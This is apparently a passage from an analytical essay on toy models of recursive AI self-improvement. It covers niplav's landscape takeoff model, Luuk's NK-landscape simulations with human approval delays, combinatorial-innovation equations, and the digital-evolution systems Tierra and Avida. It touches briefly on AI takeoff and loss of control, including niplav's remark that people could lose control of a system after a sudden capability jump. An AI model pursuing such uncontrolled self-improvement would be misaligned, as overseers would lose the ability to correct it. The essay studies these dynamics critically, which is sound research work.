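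The recorded score rises with each of these changes even though nothing has improved. With 99 proposals and normally distributed errors, the expected false gain is about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the error. Chen and colleagues offer this as a reference point, since errors in a real loop are often correlated. If every score were wrong by the same amount, the loop would accept nothing. Still, a rising curve of recorded scores is weak evidence of self-improvement unless someone tests the final system on tasks that were not used in the selection. Repeating each test also reduces the noise.

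Testing takes time as well, and greater intelligence may not shorten it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* simulates agents on NK landscapes, a standard family of artificial terrains, and represents intelligence by a number β. With probability β the agent tests the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If one hypothesis in 100 is productive, an agent with a β of 0.9 chooses a productive one about 90 per cent of the time, and an agent with a β of 0.1 about 11 per cent of the time. The more intelligent agent is therefore roughly eight times as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast, the ratio of the two values of β, however rare productive hypotheses are.

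Every test in this simulation takes the same amount of time, whichever agent runs it. When each test took 1 unit of time, an agent that always chose the best hypothesis finished in 9.4 units. When each test took 100 units, it needed 902, although the two landscapes also differed in ruggedness. Fixing the test time is a strong assumption in this setting, because a clever agent might invent a faster test, which the model doesn't allow for.

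### A map that the agent sees more of

The second model assumes that a more intelligent agent can search more of the space of possible designs. In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* (2020), the blogger niplav places algorithms on a grid with one to eight dimensions. The height of each point is that algorithm's power to search for better algorithms.

The heights come from the diamond-square algorithm, a method of drawing artificial mountains for computer graphics. As 64bitdragon's *The Diamond Square Algorithm* explains, it sets the height at the centre of a square to the average of the four corners plus a random shift, then does something similar for the midpoints of the edges. Repeating this on smaller and smaller squares fills in the terrain. Neighbouring points have similar heights, so similar algorithms are about equally good. niplav's *Generalizing the Diamond-Square Algorithm to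 n Dimensions* (2020) extends the method beyond two dimensions.

The agent starts at a random point, and four things happen at each step:

1. The agent's resources grow by 0.1 per cent, as if it were buying hardware.
2. The program sets its intelligence to the height of its present design multiplied by its resources. Any height below 1 counts as 1.
3. The agent looks at the adjacent points and moves to the highest if that is an improvement. This is hill-climbing.
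4. The agent examines every design in a box around its position and moves to the best one.

Growth in the model is explosive because a more intelligent agent searches a larger box of designs. In n dimensions, the box extends intelligence^(2/n) cells in each direction, so the number of designs inside it grows with the square of intelligence. (niplav describes the relation as cubic in the text, but it is quadratic in the code.) An agent that becomes twice as intelligent examines four times as many designs per step.

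### Why a wider search produces jumps

In a one-dimensional landscape, suppose the agent's range of sight, in cells, is the square of its intelligence. It stands at the top of a hill of height 20 with resources of 1, so it sees 400 cells in each direction. The nearest higher ground is a peak of height 60, which is 625 cells away and out of its sight. Hill-climbing doesn't help, because every path from the top leads down.

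For about 220 steps the agent's design stays the same and its intelligence grows slowly, because its resources increase by only 0.1 per cent per step. When its resources reach 1.25, its intelligence is 25 and it can see 625 cells. It moves to the peak, which triples its intelligence to 75 and lets it see 5,625 cells. If one of those cells is a peak of height 200, the agent moves there at the next step and its intelligence rises to 250, ten times what it was two steps earlier.

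The jump came when the edge of the box reached a better hill. Nothing in the outside world changed suddenly, and resources grew at the same slow rate throughout. Each jump widens the box, so one jump can set off the next.

On a bounded landscape, the agent's design stops improving once the box reaches the highest point on the grid and the agent moves there. Its intelligence then grows only as fast as its resources, which increase about 7.7-fold over a full run of 2,048 steps. If resources are held fixed, its intelligence stops growing.

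A plateau can also mean that the agent is at a local peak and will stay there until its box reaches something higher. On the largest one-dimensional landscape, which has about 16.8 million points, even the box of an agent with a design of height 256 could reach only about 4 million cells in each direction by the end of the run, so the agent might stop without coming near the highest point. This kind of plateau might end in a jump a few steps later, but on a graph it looks the same as a permanent one.

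### What happened in the 14 runs

niplav generated 14 landscapes, the largest with 43 million points, and ran the model once on each. Nine of the runs had jumps after the first step. Four had one jump, four had two, and one had three. niplav concluded that jumps seemed more numerous, later and larger in bigger landscapes and in those with more dimensions.

The results support the part of that conclusion about size much better than the part about dimensions. All five landscapes with fewer than 300,000 points had no later jumps, and all nine with more than a million points had at least one. The landscapes with the most dimensions were also among the largest, so the two effects are hard to separate. The only landscape with eight dimensions had two medium-sized early jumps, which niplav acknowledged as evidence against the idea.

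The small landscapes probably had no later jumps because the agent could search nearly all of each one almost immediately. In one, a cube with sides of 65 points, the agent's design went from a height of 11 to 79, then 173, then 246, and stopped improving. The box it searched extended 5 cells in each direction at the first step, 18 at the second and 31 at the third. niplav suspected that hill-climbing caused such early rises, but hill-climbing moves the agent only one cell per step, so the widening box is the likelier cause. The design became 21 times as powerful in three steps, yet niplav listed the run as having no discontinuities, apparently because the rises came so early. The post gives no numerical definition of a jump, so the count of nine depends partly on judgement.

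In a four-dimensional landscape, the second of two jumps made the agent about 16 times as intelligent. niplav points out that people who had controlled the system before the jump might find it much harder, or impossible, to control afterwards. After the jump, the agent's growth rate returned to its earlier 0.1 per cent per step, so it gained more intelligence with each step only because it was starting from a higher level.

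The real-world length of a run is uncertain and depends on what the resources represent. If they represent computing power that doubles every 18 months, each step lasts about 0.78 days and a full run lasts a little over four years. If they grow with the world economy, which niplav assumes doubles every 20 years, each step lasts about ten and a half days and a full run lasts 59 years.

### The author's doubts

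niplav called the conclusions "very haphazard", and the page on the author's own site carries the confidence label "highly unlikely". Some of the problems concern the size of the experiment. One run per landscape can't separate the effect of size from luck, and 43 million designs is a tiny number compared with all possible algorithms. The cross-posted copy also flags one of the two-jump runs as probably invalid because the grid had the wrong dimensions for the landscape generator.

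The agent also searches the same area repeatedly, when it could remember what it has seen or prove that a region contains nothing better. Hill-climbing adds almost nothing because the box already includes the adjacent points. Judging designs takes no effort in this model or in Wang's. In one dimension, an agent with an intelligence of 250 examines about 125,000 designs in a single step and learns the exact height of each. If testing each design took a minute, that step would last almost three months.

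niplav considered the landscape itself the biggest problem. The space of all programs probably resembles an infinite branching tree, in which each program leads to two others, one with a 0 added to its code and one with a 1. niplav didn't know how to assign heights on such a tree or how an agent should search it, and used a grid instead. The heights are also too similar. Most points in the artificial mountains have middling heights, whereas most possible algorithms are useless and a few are extremely good.

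In a later comment on the post, niplav no longer endorsed the model very much and had rather hoped that people would forget it. niplav proposed many more runs, but added that better statistics would not fix the choice of heights or the missing tree. In *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff* (2024), niplav called Davidson's 2023 model the most fleshed-out one available. Its median forecast is about three years from 20 per cent to full automation, which niplav described as fast but not very discontinuous.

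The mechanism holds despite these doubts. An agent that can search further as it improves will jump in capability if wide stretches of worse designs separate the good ones. The 14 runs provide no evidence about whether real designs are arranged that way.

### How the arrangement of good designs shapes growth

The two models make nearly opposite assumptions about how programs or designs are arranged. Wang's programs can write others from anywhere in the set, so a good program is never many links away. Wang's agent improves often, and the average over many runs is smooth. niplav's agent can reach only designs near its own, which are mostly about as good. It improves quickly while the box it searches contains better designs, then has to wait until the box grows enough to reach past the worse designs around it. Its capability therefore stays flat for long periods and then jumps suddenly.

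Both models have a best design and an agent that never accepts a design worse than its current one. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) drops both assumptions. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing each possible successor, as in Wang's model, but the programs form an infinite tree in which none appears twice. People set each program's fitness, which is the amount of computing power its descendants receive, but they don't control what it designs.

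Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. In Harris's simplest example, every program has only one possible successor, and fitness can fall with each successor, all the way down to zero. He proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which roughly means a line of descendants just like it. Wang's rule gives similar protection by keeping the current program until a better one is found.

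The rarity of very good designs matters as much as their position. In a version of niplav's model without the map, the agent would examine new designs at random, still in numbers that grow with the square of its intelligence. If designs twice as good are always four times as rare, then after each doubling of intelligence the agent must examine four times as many designs to double it again, but it also examines them four times as fast. Every doubling therefore takes about the same time, and growth is exponential on average.

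If designs twice as good are twice as rare, each doubling of intelligence takes half as long as the last, and intelligence reaches infinity in finite time. If they are eight times as rare, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and growth is roughly linear. In general, if designs twice as good are 2^a times as rare, the average curve for intelligence, A, follows the power law dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 3 − a.

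If the search volume were cubic in intelligence, r would be 4 − a instead. The discrepancy between niplav's text and code could therefore determine whether the model has a singularity. With a = 2.5, the quadratic version grows more slowly than an exponential, while the cubic version has a singularity. Neither Wang nor niplav gives data on how quickly real AI designs become rarer as they get better, or on how much faster a more intelligent agent could search them.

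niplav later suggested that the values should follow a lognormal distribution, in which most are small and a few are very large. In the version without a map, a lognormal distribution can produce accelerating growth at first. Eventually, though, better designs become rare faster than the search expands, and the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

The rarity of good designs also affects how smooth a single run looks. If designs twice as good are four times as rare and the agent examines them one at a time, a quarter of new records are at least double the previous record, however high that was. If quality instead follows a bell curve, new records tend to beat the previous ones by smaller and smaller margins. According to niplav, the heights of the artificial mountains are much too close to a bell curve. Drawing them from a distribution with a few outstanding designs would probably make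 the jumps rarer and larger.

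## Agents that build new skills from old ones

The agents in Wang's and niplav's models replace each design with a better one and make no further use of the old one. Kraikivski instead proposed a program that would keep its existing functions and combine them into new ones. In models of this kind, capability is a count of skills, tools or circuits. The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the count, which can be enough to produce a long period of slow growth followed by a burst.

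### Counting combinations

Suppose each pair of skills has a 1 per cent chance of yielding a new skill at every step. An agent with 10 skills has 45 pairs, so it gains 0.45 skills per step on average. An agent with 100 skills has 4,950 pairs and gains 49.5. Having ten times as many skills brings 110 times as many new ones, and the growth rate rises from 4.5 to 49.5 per cent per step.

When the agent has many skills, its growth rate is proportional to the square of the number of skills. This is the power law with r = 2, so the model has a singularity. If new skills arrive one at a time and the agent can use them immediately, going from 10 skills to infinity takes 22.2 steps on average. Getting from 10 skills to 19 takes half of that time. The agent reaches 100 skills after about 20 steps and goes from 100 to infinity in the last two.

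The example assumes that a pair can keep yielding new skills forever. Suppose instead that the agent tries each pair only once, and that 1 per cent of pairs yield a new skill. An agent with 10 skills has 45 pairs, which yield 0.45 new skills. Each new skill creates only about 10 new pairs, which yield another 0.1 of a skill, so the agent stalls at about 10.5 skills on average. An agent that starts with 100 skills gets 49.5 new ones from its existing pairs. Each of those creates more than 100 further pairs, which yield more than one further skill, so its number of skills grows without limit. If we ignore luck, the dividing line is at about 50 starting skills, the kind of critical size that von Neumann described.

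Even above the line, growth must eventually stop if the number of possible skills is finite. *Towards a physics of evolution* describes a "fully populated" phase in a model of technological networks, where each new element enables so many others that nearly all possible elements eventually appear.

### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the things that could arise next, given what exists now. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, start from an equation for how it feeds growth:

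M(t+1) = M(t) + α₁C(M(t), 1) + α₂C(M(t), 2) + α₃C(M(t), 3) + …

M(t) is the number of items at time t, and C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. The sum runs up to combinations of all M(t) items. The weight αᵢ is the chance that a combination of i items produces something new, and it falls as i rises. *Biocosmology* (2022), which calls this formula the TAP equation, assumes that larger combinations are harder to find and test.

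Steel and colleagues turn the equation into a random process in continuous time and work through the case αᵢ = 0.01ⁱ. With 10 items, a new one arrives about every 10 units of time. With 100 items, 1.7 arrive per unit, and with 1,000 items, about 21,000 do. Starting from 10 items, the number of items becomes infinite after 241.73 units on average, with a standard deviation of 12.26. About 195 of those units pass before the count reaches 100. From 1,000 items, the remaining time is about 0.005 units.

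Combination plays very little part in the quiet period in this example. The first term of the equation represents single items producing new ones on their own, and at 10 items it accounts for 96 per cent of the growth. Pairs don't contribute more than single items until there are about 200 items, when only about 15 units of time remain. Until the count reaches 100, the growth rate rises slowly from 1.0 to 1.7 per cent per unit of time, so someone who measured growth over that period might well mistake it for ordinary exponential growth.

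If only the first term is present, growth is exponential. Steel and colleagues prove that if combinations of two or more items have any chance of success, however small, the count reaches infinity in finite time. Their proof assumes that the weights depend on the number of parts in a combination, not on the number of existing items. In the example with pairs, growth would be only exponential if the chance of success fell in proportion to the number of skills, and roughly linear if it fell in proportion to the square of that number. The count therefore reaches infinity in finite time only if combinations stay about as likely to succeed as they were at the start, which is a strong assumption about any real field of research.

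Items can also disappear. When each item had a 1 per cent chance of being lost per unit of time, 7 of 10 simulated runs exploded and 3 died out. Steel and colleagues show that every run must eventually do one or the other, so this model never levels off. With these numbers, losses exactly cancel the growth from single items, so net growth comes only from combinations. At 10 items, combinations add about one item every 200 units of time. The outcome depends on chance until the count reaches about 100, after which the explosion follows quickly.

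Steel and colleagues compare the "hockey-stick" curve with the history of human tools and of world economic output. The resemblance is qualitative, since they did not fit the weights to data. They acknowledge that a simpler process would give the same curve if outside factors, such as mass production and international trade, had raised its growth rate over a century or two.

### Circuits made of circuits

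The equation treats every new item as useful. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004; published in *Complexity* in 2006) describes a computer experiment that keeps only useful items, which are logic circuits. The program starts with only the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. At each step it wires together between 2 and 12 components at random and compares the result with a list of "needs", which are functions such as adding two binary numbers. If the new circuit comes closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit, or does the same job more efficiently, the program stores it as a component for later use.

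In 250,000 steps, the program built circuits as complex as a 4-bit adder, which adds two four-digit binary numbers. Given a shorter list of needs chosen for their use in addition, it built an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and there are more than 10^177,554 possible functions of that size, so wiring NAND gates together at random would have had practically no chance of producing one.

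The program found new circuits in clusters. Soon after it found a circuit for OR, it found versions with three, four and five inputs. These bursts come from the structure of the problem, in which one component can be useful for building many others, and they can occur even if the number of circuits isn't growing toward infinity.

The program's progress depended heavily on the list of needs. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder, a small circuit that adds two digits and a carried digit, from the shorter list, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. Biologists had reported a similar dependence on intermediate rewards in Avida, a system of evolving programs. A long and varied list also slowed progress towards any particular target, and some runs took more than 675,000 steps to reach a 4-bit adder. Random functions were poor stepping stones, and the program often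 could not reach them as goals either.

People supplied the intermediate steps in this experiment. A self-improving agent would have to judge for itself which partly useful skills to keep, and the experiment doesn't show how well it could do that.

The experiment also shows a problem with measuring progress by counting skills. When the program finds a better circuit, it replaces the old one everywhere. Some components then drop out of use, and their own parts may follow. The number of circuits in use can therefore fall because the program has improved. Arthur and Polak found many small collapses of this kind and a few large ones. Their sizes roughly followed a power law, though the networks were too small to test this well.

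*An -ology of technology*, a review of Arthur's later book in Issues in Science and Technology, asks what predictive power his theory provides. The simulation provides very little for predicting growth curves, because a random wiring doesn't correspond to any particular amount of engineering work and the finite list of needs limits how far the program can progress.

### Bursts and losses

The same mechanism appears in a model of prehistoric tools by the biologists Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015), in *Evolution in leaps*. They wanted to explain why the archaeological record contains long periods of little change, sudden bursts and occasional large losses. New tools come from three processes:

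- A "lucky leap" is a rare invention, such as the fishing net, that doesn't depend on what people already have.
- Each leap makes between 1 and 20 related tools possible, such as a weight to sink the net, and people find these much faster.
- A leap can also combine with existing tools, although only some of the combinations are useful.

How the number of tools grows depends on which processes the model includes. With leaps alone and no losses, the average number of tools rises linearly. Adding related tools makes growth stepwise, because each leap brings a cluster of inventions after a wait. Combinations speed up growth by an amount that depends on what can be combined. If leaps combine only with other leaps, the expected number of combinations rises with the square of time (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2016, *Game-Changing Innovations*). If leaps can also combine with earlier combinations,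 and nothing is lost, growth is exponential.

There is no singularity even then, probably because every combination needs a leap. If a fifth of combinations are useful, each leap adds about 20 per cent to the stock of tools, but leaps occur at a constant rate. In the model of Steel and colleagues, which does reach a singularity, any item can combine with any other, and new items can be combined immediately.

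The frequency of leaps also affects the shape of the growth curve. The World Economic Forum's *How does innovation lead to cultural evolution?* (2015) explains that frequent leaps can produce smooth, accelerating growth, while rare ones produce separate bursts. Each burst ends when people have found the related tools, and a single burst doesn't show whether growth is accelerating in the long run.

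When the model includes random losses, the number of tools settles at a level where gains and losses balance. That level depends strongly on population size, because a larger population invents more and forgets less. Doubling the population multiplies the number of leaps by 4 and the number of combinations by 16. Losing a leap also removes the tools that depend on it, which makes large collapses possible. Kolodny and colleagues produced even larger collapses by letting the environment change about once every 1,000 steps, with each tool having only a 10 per cent chance of being useful in the new conditions.

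Random forgetting may not carry over to software, which can keep backups, but dependence between skills probably does. If an agent has built 50 skills on one tool and that tool stops working, the agent may lose all 50 at once.

Contact between groups can also set off a burst. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* extends the model to several populations and suggests that large jumps in the archaeological record could come from increased contact between them. When two agents pool their skills, they have about twice as many pairs to try, even though they are no cleverer than before. If each agent has 50 skills that the other lacks, they have 2,450 pairs between them when working separately and 4,950 after pooling.

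Some evidence from real programming supports the distinction between leaps and smaller steps. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) studied contests held over 14 years in which people could copy and modify each other's entries. There were 16 successful "tweaks" of the current best entry for every successful leap, and the results of leaps varied much more. Most entries borrowed from only a few sources, but repeated copying eventually combined ideas from many. The participants were human, and the ratio does not measure how quickly useful combinations become available.

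### Better guesses and slow tests

All of these agents try combinations of skills at random or at a fixed rate, no matter how capable they become. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, by Hendrik Luuk of Pfizer and the University of Tartu, the main variable is instead how well the agent chooses which skills to combine.

His agent searches an NK landscape, which Kauffman devised. Each point on the landscape is a setting of N switches, and each switch stands for a hypothesis that the agent can adopt. Every switch contributes a random amount between 0 and 1, which depends on its own setting and the settings of K other switches. The point's score is the average of the N contributions. If K is 0, the agent can judge each switch separately and there is only one peak. As K rises, a flip that would help now may hurt after the agent has flipped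 another switch, and the landscape has more local optima. Luuk uses 100 switches and sets K at 2, 4 or 6.

A tree of prerequisites determines which hypotheses the agent can test. Some hypotheses are "noise" and never change the score. At each step, the agent picks one available hypothesis and spends a fixed amount of time testing it. If the score rises, the agent adopts the hypothesis, which may unlock others; otherwise it discards the hypothesis for good.

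Intelligence is again β, the probability that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. If r is the share of available hypotheses that would raise the score, the chance that a test succeeds is

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

Suppose that 10 per cent of hypotheses are productive (r = 0.1). An agent with β = 0.9 then succeeds in 91 per cent of its tests (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds in 19 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), so the first agent is 4.8 times as fast. If half the hypotheses are productive, it is only 1.7 times as fast.

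The formula also explains why the ratio stays below 9. The weaker agent picks at random more often, so random picks raise its success rate by a larger proportion and keep the ratio below 0.9/0.1. As productive hypotheses become rarer, random picks contribute less and the ratio approaches 9.

This ceiling is the ratio of two β values that the modeller chose, so it reflects the model's assumptions rather than a finding. Against an agent with a β of 0.0009, the ceiling is 1,000. The argument also assumes that β stays the same however hard the problem is. In a difficult field, a weak researcher's ability to spot the best hypothesis might fall sharply while a strong researcher's changes little. The ratio of their β values would then rise with difficulty, and so would the ceiling.

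Luuk ran six scenarios with 100 replications each, and agents with different values of β faced the same landscapes. In two scenarios, 10 of the hypotheses needed approval, so they took 20 times as long to test where tests were fast and 5 times as long where tests were slow. The times below are the average time until an agent's last gain in score.

| Scenario | Known at start | Noise per real hypothesis | Time per test | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | Speed-up |
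|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 70% | 0 | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Some noise | 70% | 3 | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Fast tests | 10% | 9 | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Fast tests with approvals | 10% | 9 | 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Slow tests | 10% | 9 | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Slow tests with approvals | 10% | 9 | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The speed-ups range from 1.8 to 8.9, all below the ceiling. Adding noise raised the ratio mainly by slowing the weaker agent, which took more than four times as long, while the intelligent agent needed only about one more unit of time. The advantage from intelligence can therefore become much larger while the best agent's rate of progress barely changes.

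The formula is only a rough guide to these runs. Luuk puts the effective success rate in the last four scenarios at about 5 per cent, which would give a speed-up of 6.2, but the two scenarios without approvals gave 8.6 and 8.9. The prerequisites probably keep most real hypotheses out of reach at any one time, which makes productive ones rarer among those available. The formula also assumes a fixed pool of hypotheses, but the pool changes as the agent works through it.

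The speed of progress depends mainly on how long each test takes. The agent that always picked the best hypothesis took 9.4 units of time with fast tests and 902 with slow ones, but ran about nine tests in both cases. The landscape with slow tests was also more rugged, but this made little difference to the number of tests, so nearly all of the gap comes from waiting for results.

Approvals slowed the intelligent agent more because it had less other work to do. With fast tests, they made the agent with β = 0.9 take almost five times as long and the agent with β = 0.1 only 1.6 times as long. The same reasoning applies to any delay that intelligence doesn't shorten, including a wait for computing power.

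### If the agent could improve its guesses

In the simulation, a discovery gives the agent more hypotheses to test but doesn't make it better at choosing among them or faster at testing them, because no step in the methods appendix changes β or the time per test during a run. Luuk nonetheless treats the unlocking of hypotheses as recursive self-improvement "in miniature".

This leaves the intelligent agent almost no room to accelerate. With β = 0.9, at least 90 per cent of its tests succeed as long as a productive hypothesis is available, so unlocking more hypotheses can raise its speed by at most 11 per cent. It runs one test at a time, and each test confirms at most one hypothesis, so the number of discoveries rises almost linearly and then stops. On average, agents at every level confirmed only 9 to 12 hypotheses per run and ended with about the same score. The runs probably ended so early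 because a failed hypothesis closes off everything that depends on it.

If each discovery raised β by 0.1, from 0.1 up to a maximum of 0.9, and 1 per cent of hypotheses were productive, the first discovery would take about nine tests and the tenth about one. Ten discoveries would take 28 tests, compared with 92 for an agent whose β stayed at 0.1 and 11 for one whose β was 0.9 from the start. A graph of discoveries against tests would curve upwards until β reached 0.9, then continue in a straight line.

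Raising β therefore produces a burst of discoveries but no lasting acceleration, because β can't exceed 1 and even a perfect chooser makes only one discovery per test. Luuk's ceiling still holds against this objection, but discoveries that shorten tests are a much stronger challenge to it. If each discovery cut the time per test by 10 per cent, an agent that always chose well could make any number of discoveries in less than 10 times the length of its first test, provided the world contained enough of them. A minimum test time would prevent this, as in Ord's theorem.

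Luuk replies that a new test method is itself a hypothesis, which the agent must check at the old, slow speed. That is true, but the agent has to check the method only once and benefits in every later test. He acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster.

If an agent could also test every available hypothesis at once, it wouldn't need to choose well among them and would advance through the tree one layer at a time. Luuk points out that running more tests in parallel doesn't shorten the wait when one test depends on the result of another. The depth of the tree would then limit progress more than the number of hypotheses.

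He also notes that the simulation doesn't let agents combine earlier results into new ones, which is what causes explosive growth in the adjacent-possible equation. His simulated world contains 100 real hypotheses from the start, and discoveries cannot add more. The lack of runaway growth in the simulation is therefore not evidence against such growth where skills do combine.

The 2016 model by Kolodny and colleagues is a closer test of what happens when discoveries change the rules. A few rare inventions, such as a farming technique, multiply the population by between 1.2 and 1.6. Others, such as writing, reduce the rate at which people lose tools. Each of these inventions raises the level at which gains and losses balance, and the number of tools climbs towards the new level. The curve looks like a staircase with long flat steps when the inventions are far apart in time, and rises more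 gradually when several come close together. Two runs with identical parameters produced one curve of each kind, so the shape of a single curve is a poor guide to the process that produced it.

These runs don't produce runaway growth because Kolodny and colleagues assume that the chance of a leap increasing the population is inversely proportional to population size. Larger populations make more leaps, but the two effects cancel, so leaps that increase the population arrive at a constant rate. If that chance stayed the same as the population grew, each increase would bring the next one sooner, and the population would on average follow the power law with r = 2.

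## Agents that copy themselves and evolve as populations

In the models of Kolodny and colleagues, the population grows only when someone happens to invent something like farming, but a program can multiply by copying itself. Replication was the third strategy in the 2019 proposal by Kraikivski, who expected a large population of independently evolving programs to gain skills faster than a single program.

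Identical copies of an agent add labour, with diminishing returns when they work in parallel, but no new skills. A population gains new skills only if some copies differ from the original and the more successful ones leave more copies of their own. Digital-evolution experiments run this process with tiny programs. These have little in common with modern AI systems, but an experimenter can trace every mutation and rerun the whole history with one rule changed.

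### Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described Tierra, a program that imitates a complete computer with its own processors, memory and machine language. He placed in it a single program of 80 instructions that could copy itself and do nothing else. Processor time serves as energy in this world and memory as material, in the comparison made by Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. A few rules then produce evolution:

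- Each program in turn gets a small slice of processor time.
- When the memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. Older programs and those that make many errors tend to go first.
- Copying is imperfect, with about one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.
- A program can read and run another program's code but can't overwrite it.

Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program. Ray therefore gave Tierra a language of only 32 instructions and let programs find pieces of code by matching patterns instead of using exact numerical addresses.

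The first program and its descendants fill the memory once the system has executed about 400,000 instructions. By then there are about 375 of them, after between eight and nine doublings. Copying makes a population grow exponentially only until resources run out, after which one kind of program can spread only by displacing another.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. In one case, a single flipped bit made a program treat the start of its copying routine as its own end. It therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring that lacked the routine. These parasites could not reproduce alone, but they could run a neighbour's copying routine. Resistant hosts evolved, followed by parasites that overcame the resistance. Hyper-parasites evolved next, and they captured a parasite's processor and made it copy them instead.

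Ray did not design any of these strategies. But a parasite that has lost its copying routine can outcompete its ancestor even though it can do less. Tierra selects for getting copied, which may be quite different from what a researcher would call capability.

In long runs that gave no built-in advantage to short or long programs, program length changed in jumps. Programs of about 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then took over within another 1 or 2 million executed instructions. On the larger computers that Ray used, the first period would have lasted between 3 and 24 hours, and the takeover a minute or two. These jumps show a change in length rather than capability, and the longer programs had no task except to reproduce.

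Two communities died out soon after their dominant programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray, who had not lowered the error rate, suspected that the programs had become too long to copy themselves reliably. At his usual rates, a program of 80 instructions has an error in at most one copy in 12, while one of 1,400 instructions has between 0.6 and 1.4 errors per copy. An agent that becomes more complex therefore needs more accurate copying to keep what it has gained.

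### The Avida experiment

Tierra has no tasks, so it can't show whether evolving programs acquire difficult skills. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested this with Avida, a system that gives programs extra processor time for performing logic functions.

Each population started with 3,600 identical programs. Each program had 50 instructions, 15 that copied it and 35 that did nothing. Every new program replaced a neighbour or its own parent, so the population stayed the same size. Programs ran faster if they performed any of nine functions. The simplest, such as NOT, doubled a program's speed, and the multiplier doubled for each further NAND operation a function needed. EQU, the hardest, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. It needs at least five NAND operations and multiplied a program's speed by 32. The shortest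 program the team could write for it had 19 instructions.

The rewards also multiply together, so a program that performs all nine functions gets 2^25 (about 34 million) times as much processor time as an equally long program that performs none.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
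| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it, although they tried more designs, an average of 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million when every function was rewarded. Evolving EQU required rewards for enough simpler functions, but no particular one was essential. The middle row covers 36 different sets of rewards, and at least one population evolved EQU under each.

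The team traced one population's line of descent mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at step 111, when a single instruction changed. It depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and simpler functions also used 22 of those. On a graph of rewards, EQU would look like a sudden breakthrough, although nearly all of its parts had evolved earlier for other purposes. The height of the jump is not very informative, because the researchers chose the size of the reward.

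One step before EQU appeared, a mutation had destroyed the NAND function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the team reversed this mutation, EQU disappeared. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, the first program to perform EQU depended on a harmful mutation from one step earlier. The agents in Wang's and niplav's models never accept a worse design, so they could not have evolved this way. A population can, because a few inferior variants survive for a while beside the better ones.

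Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. That is a good answer for biology, but a self-improving agent may need skills that it can't reach through a series of steps that each bring a benefit.

Avida also lacks the feedback behind the accelerating curves of Solomonoff and Moravec. The system executes an average of 30 instructions per program in each unit of time, however capable the programs are. A better program gets a larger share of these instructions, but the population as a whole never gets faster.

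### Measuring whether novelty continues

Many digital worlds go through a period of rapid innovation and then produce little that is new. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard devised measures of "evolutionary activity" to compare such histories, and *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) applied them to artificial systems and the fossil record.

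Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, gave each type of program a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the type exists. They then calculated three quantities:

- Diversity, D, is the number of types present.
- Mean activity is the sum of all the counters divided by D. If three types have existed for 10, 40 and 100 steps, the mean is 50.
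- New activity is the part of this mean that comes from types whose counters have only just become high enough to suggest that they are well adapted.

A type can also last a long time by luck. Bedau and colleagues therefore ran a "neutral shadow" alongside each simulation, with births and deaths at the same moments, but chose at random which agents reproduced and which died. They counted only activity above the shadow's level as adaptation.

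They sorted histories into three classes. Class 1 histories have no adaptive activity. In class 2, new adaptations keep appearing, but diversity and mean activity are bounded. In class 3, new adaptations keep appearing and diversity is unbounded.

Bedau and colleagues tested Echo, John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and exchange genetic material. Its runs fell into class 1 or class 2 at every setting they tried. Two sets of fossil data, one covering 7,111 families of organisms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals, fell into class 3. The team suspected that no artificial system of the time belonged in class 3. They acknowledged that recent fossils are easier to find than old ones, which could exaggerate the rise in diversity.

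The word "bounded" is misleading here. By their definition, a quantity is unbounded only if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time. Diversity that grew with the square root of time would therefore count as bounded, even though it would never stop growing. The definition also refers to infinite time, so a finite run can only suggest which class a system belongs to.

Diversity also cannot exceed the number of programs. Avida had room for only 3,600, so its diversity was bounded whatever programs evolved. Bedau and colleagues noted that total activity could also grow without limit if diversity stayed bounded but mean activity was unbounded, though they had never seen this happen.

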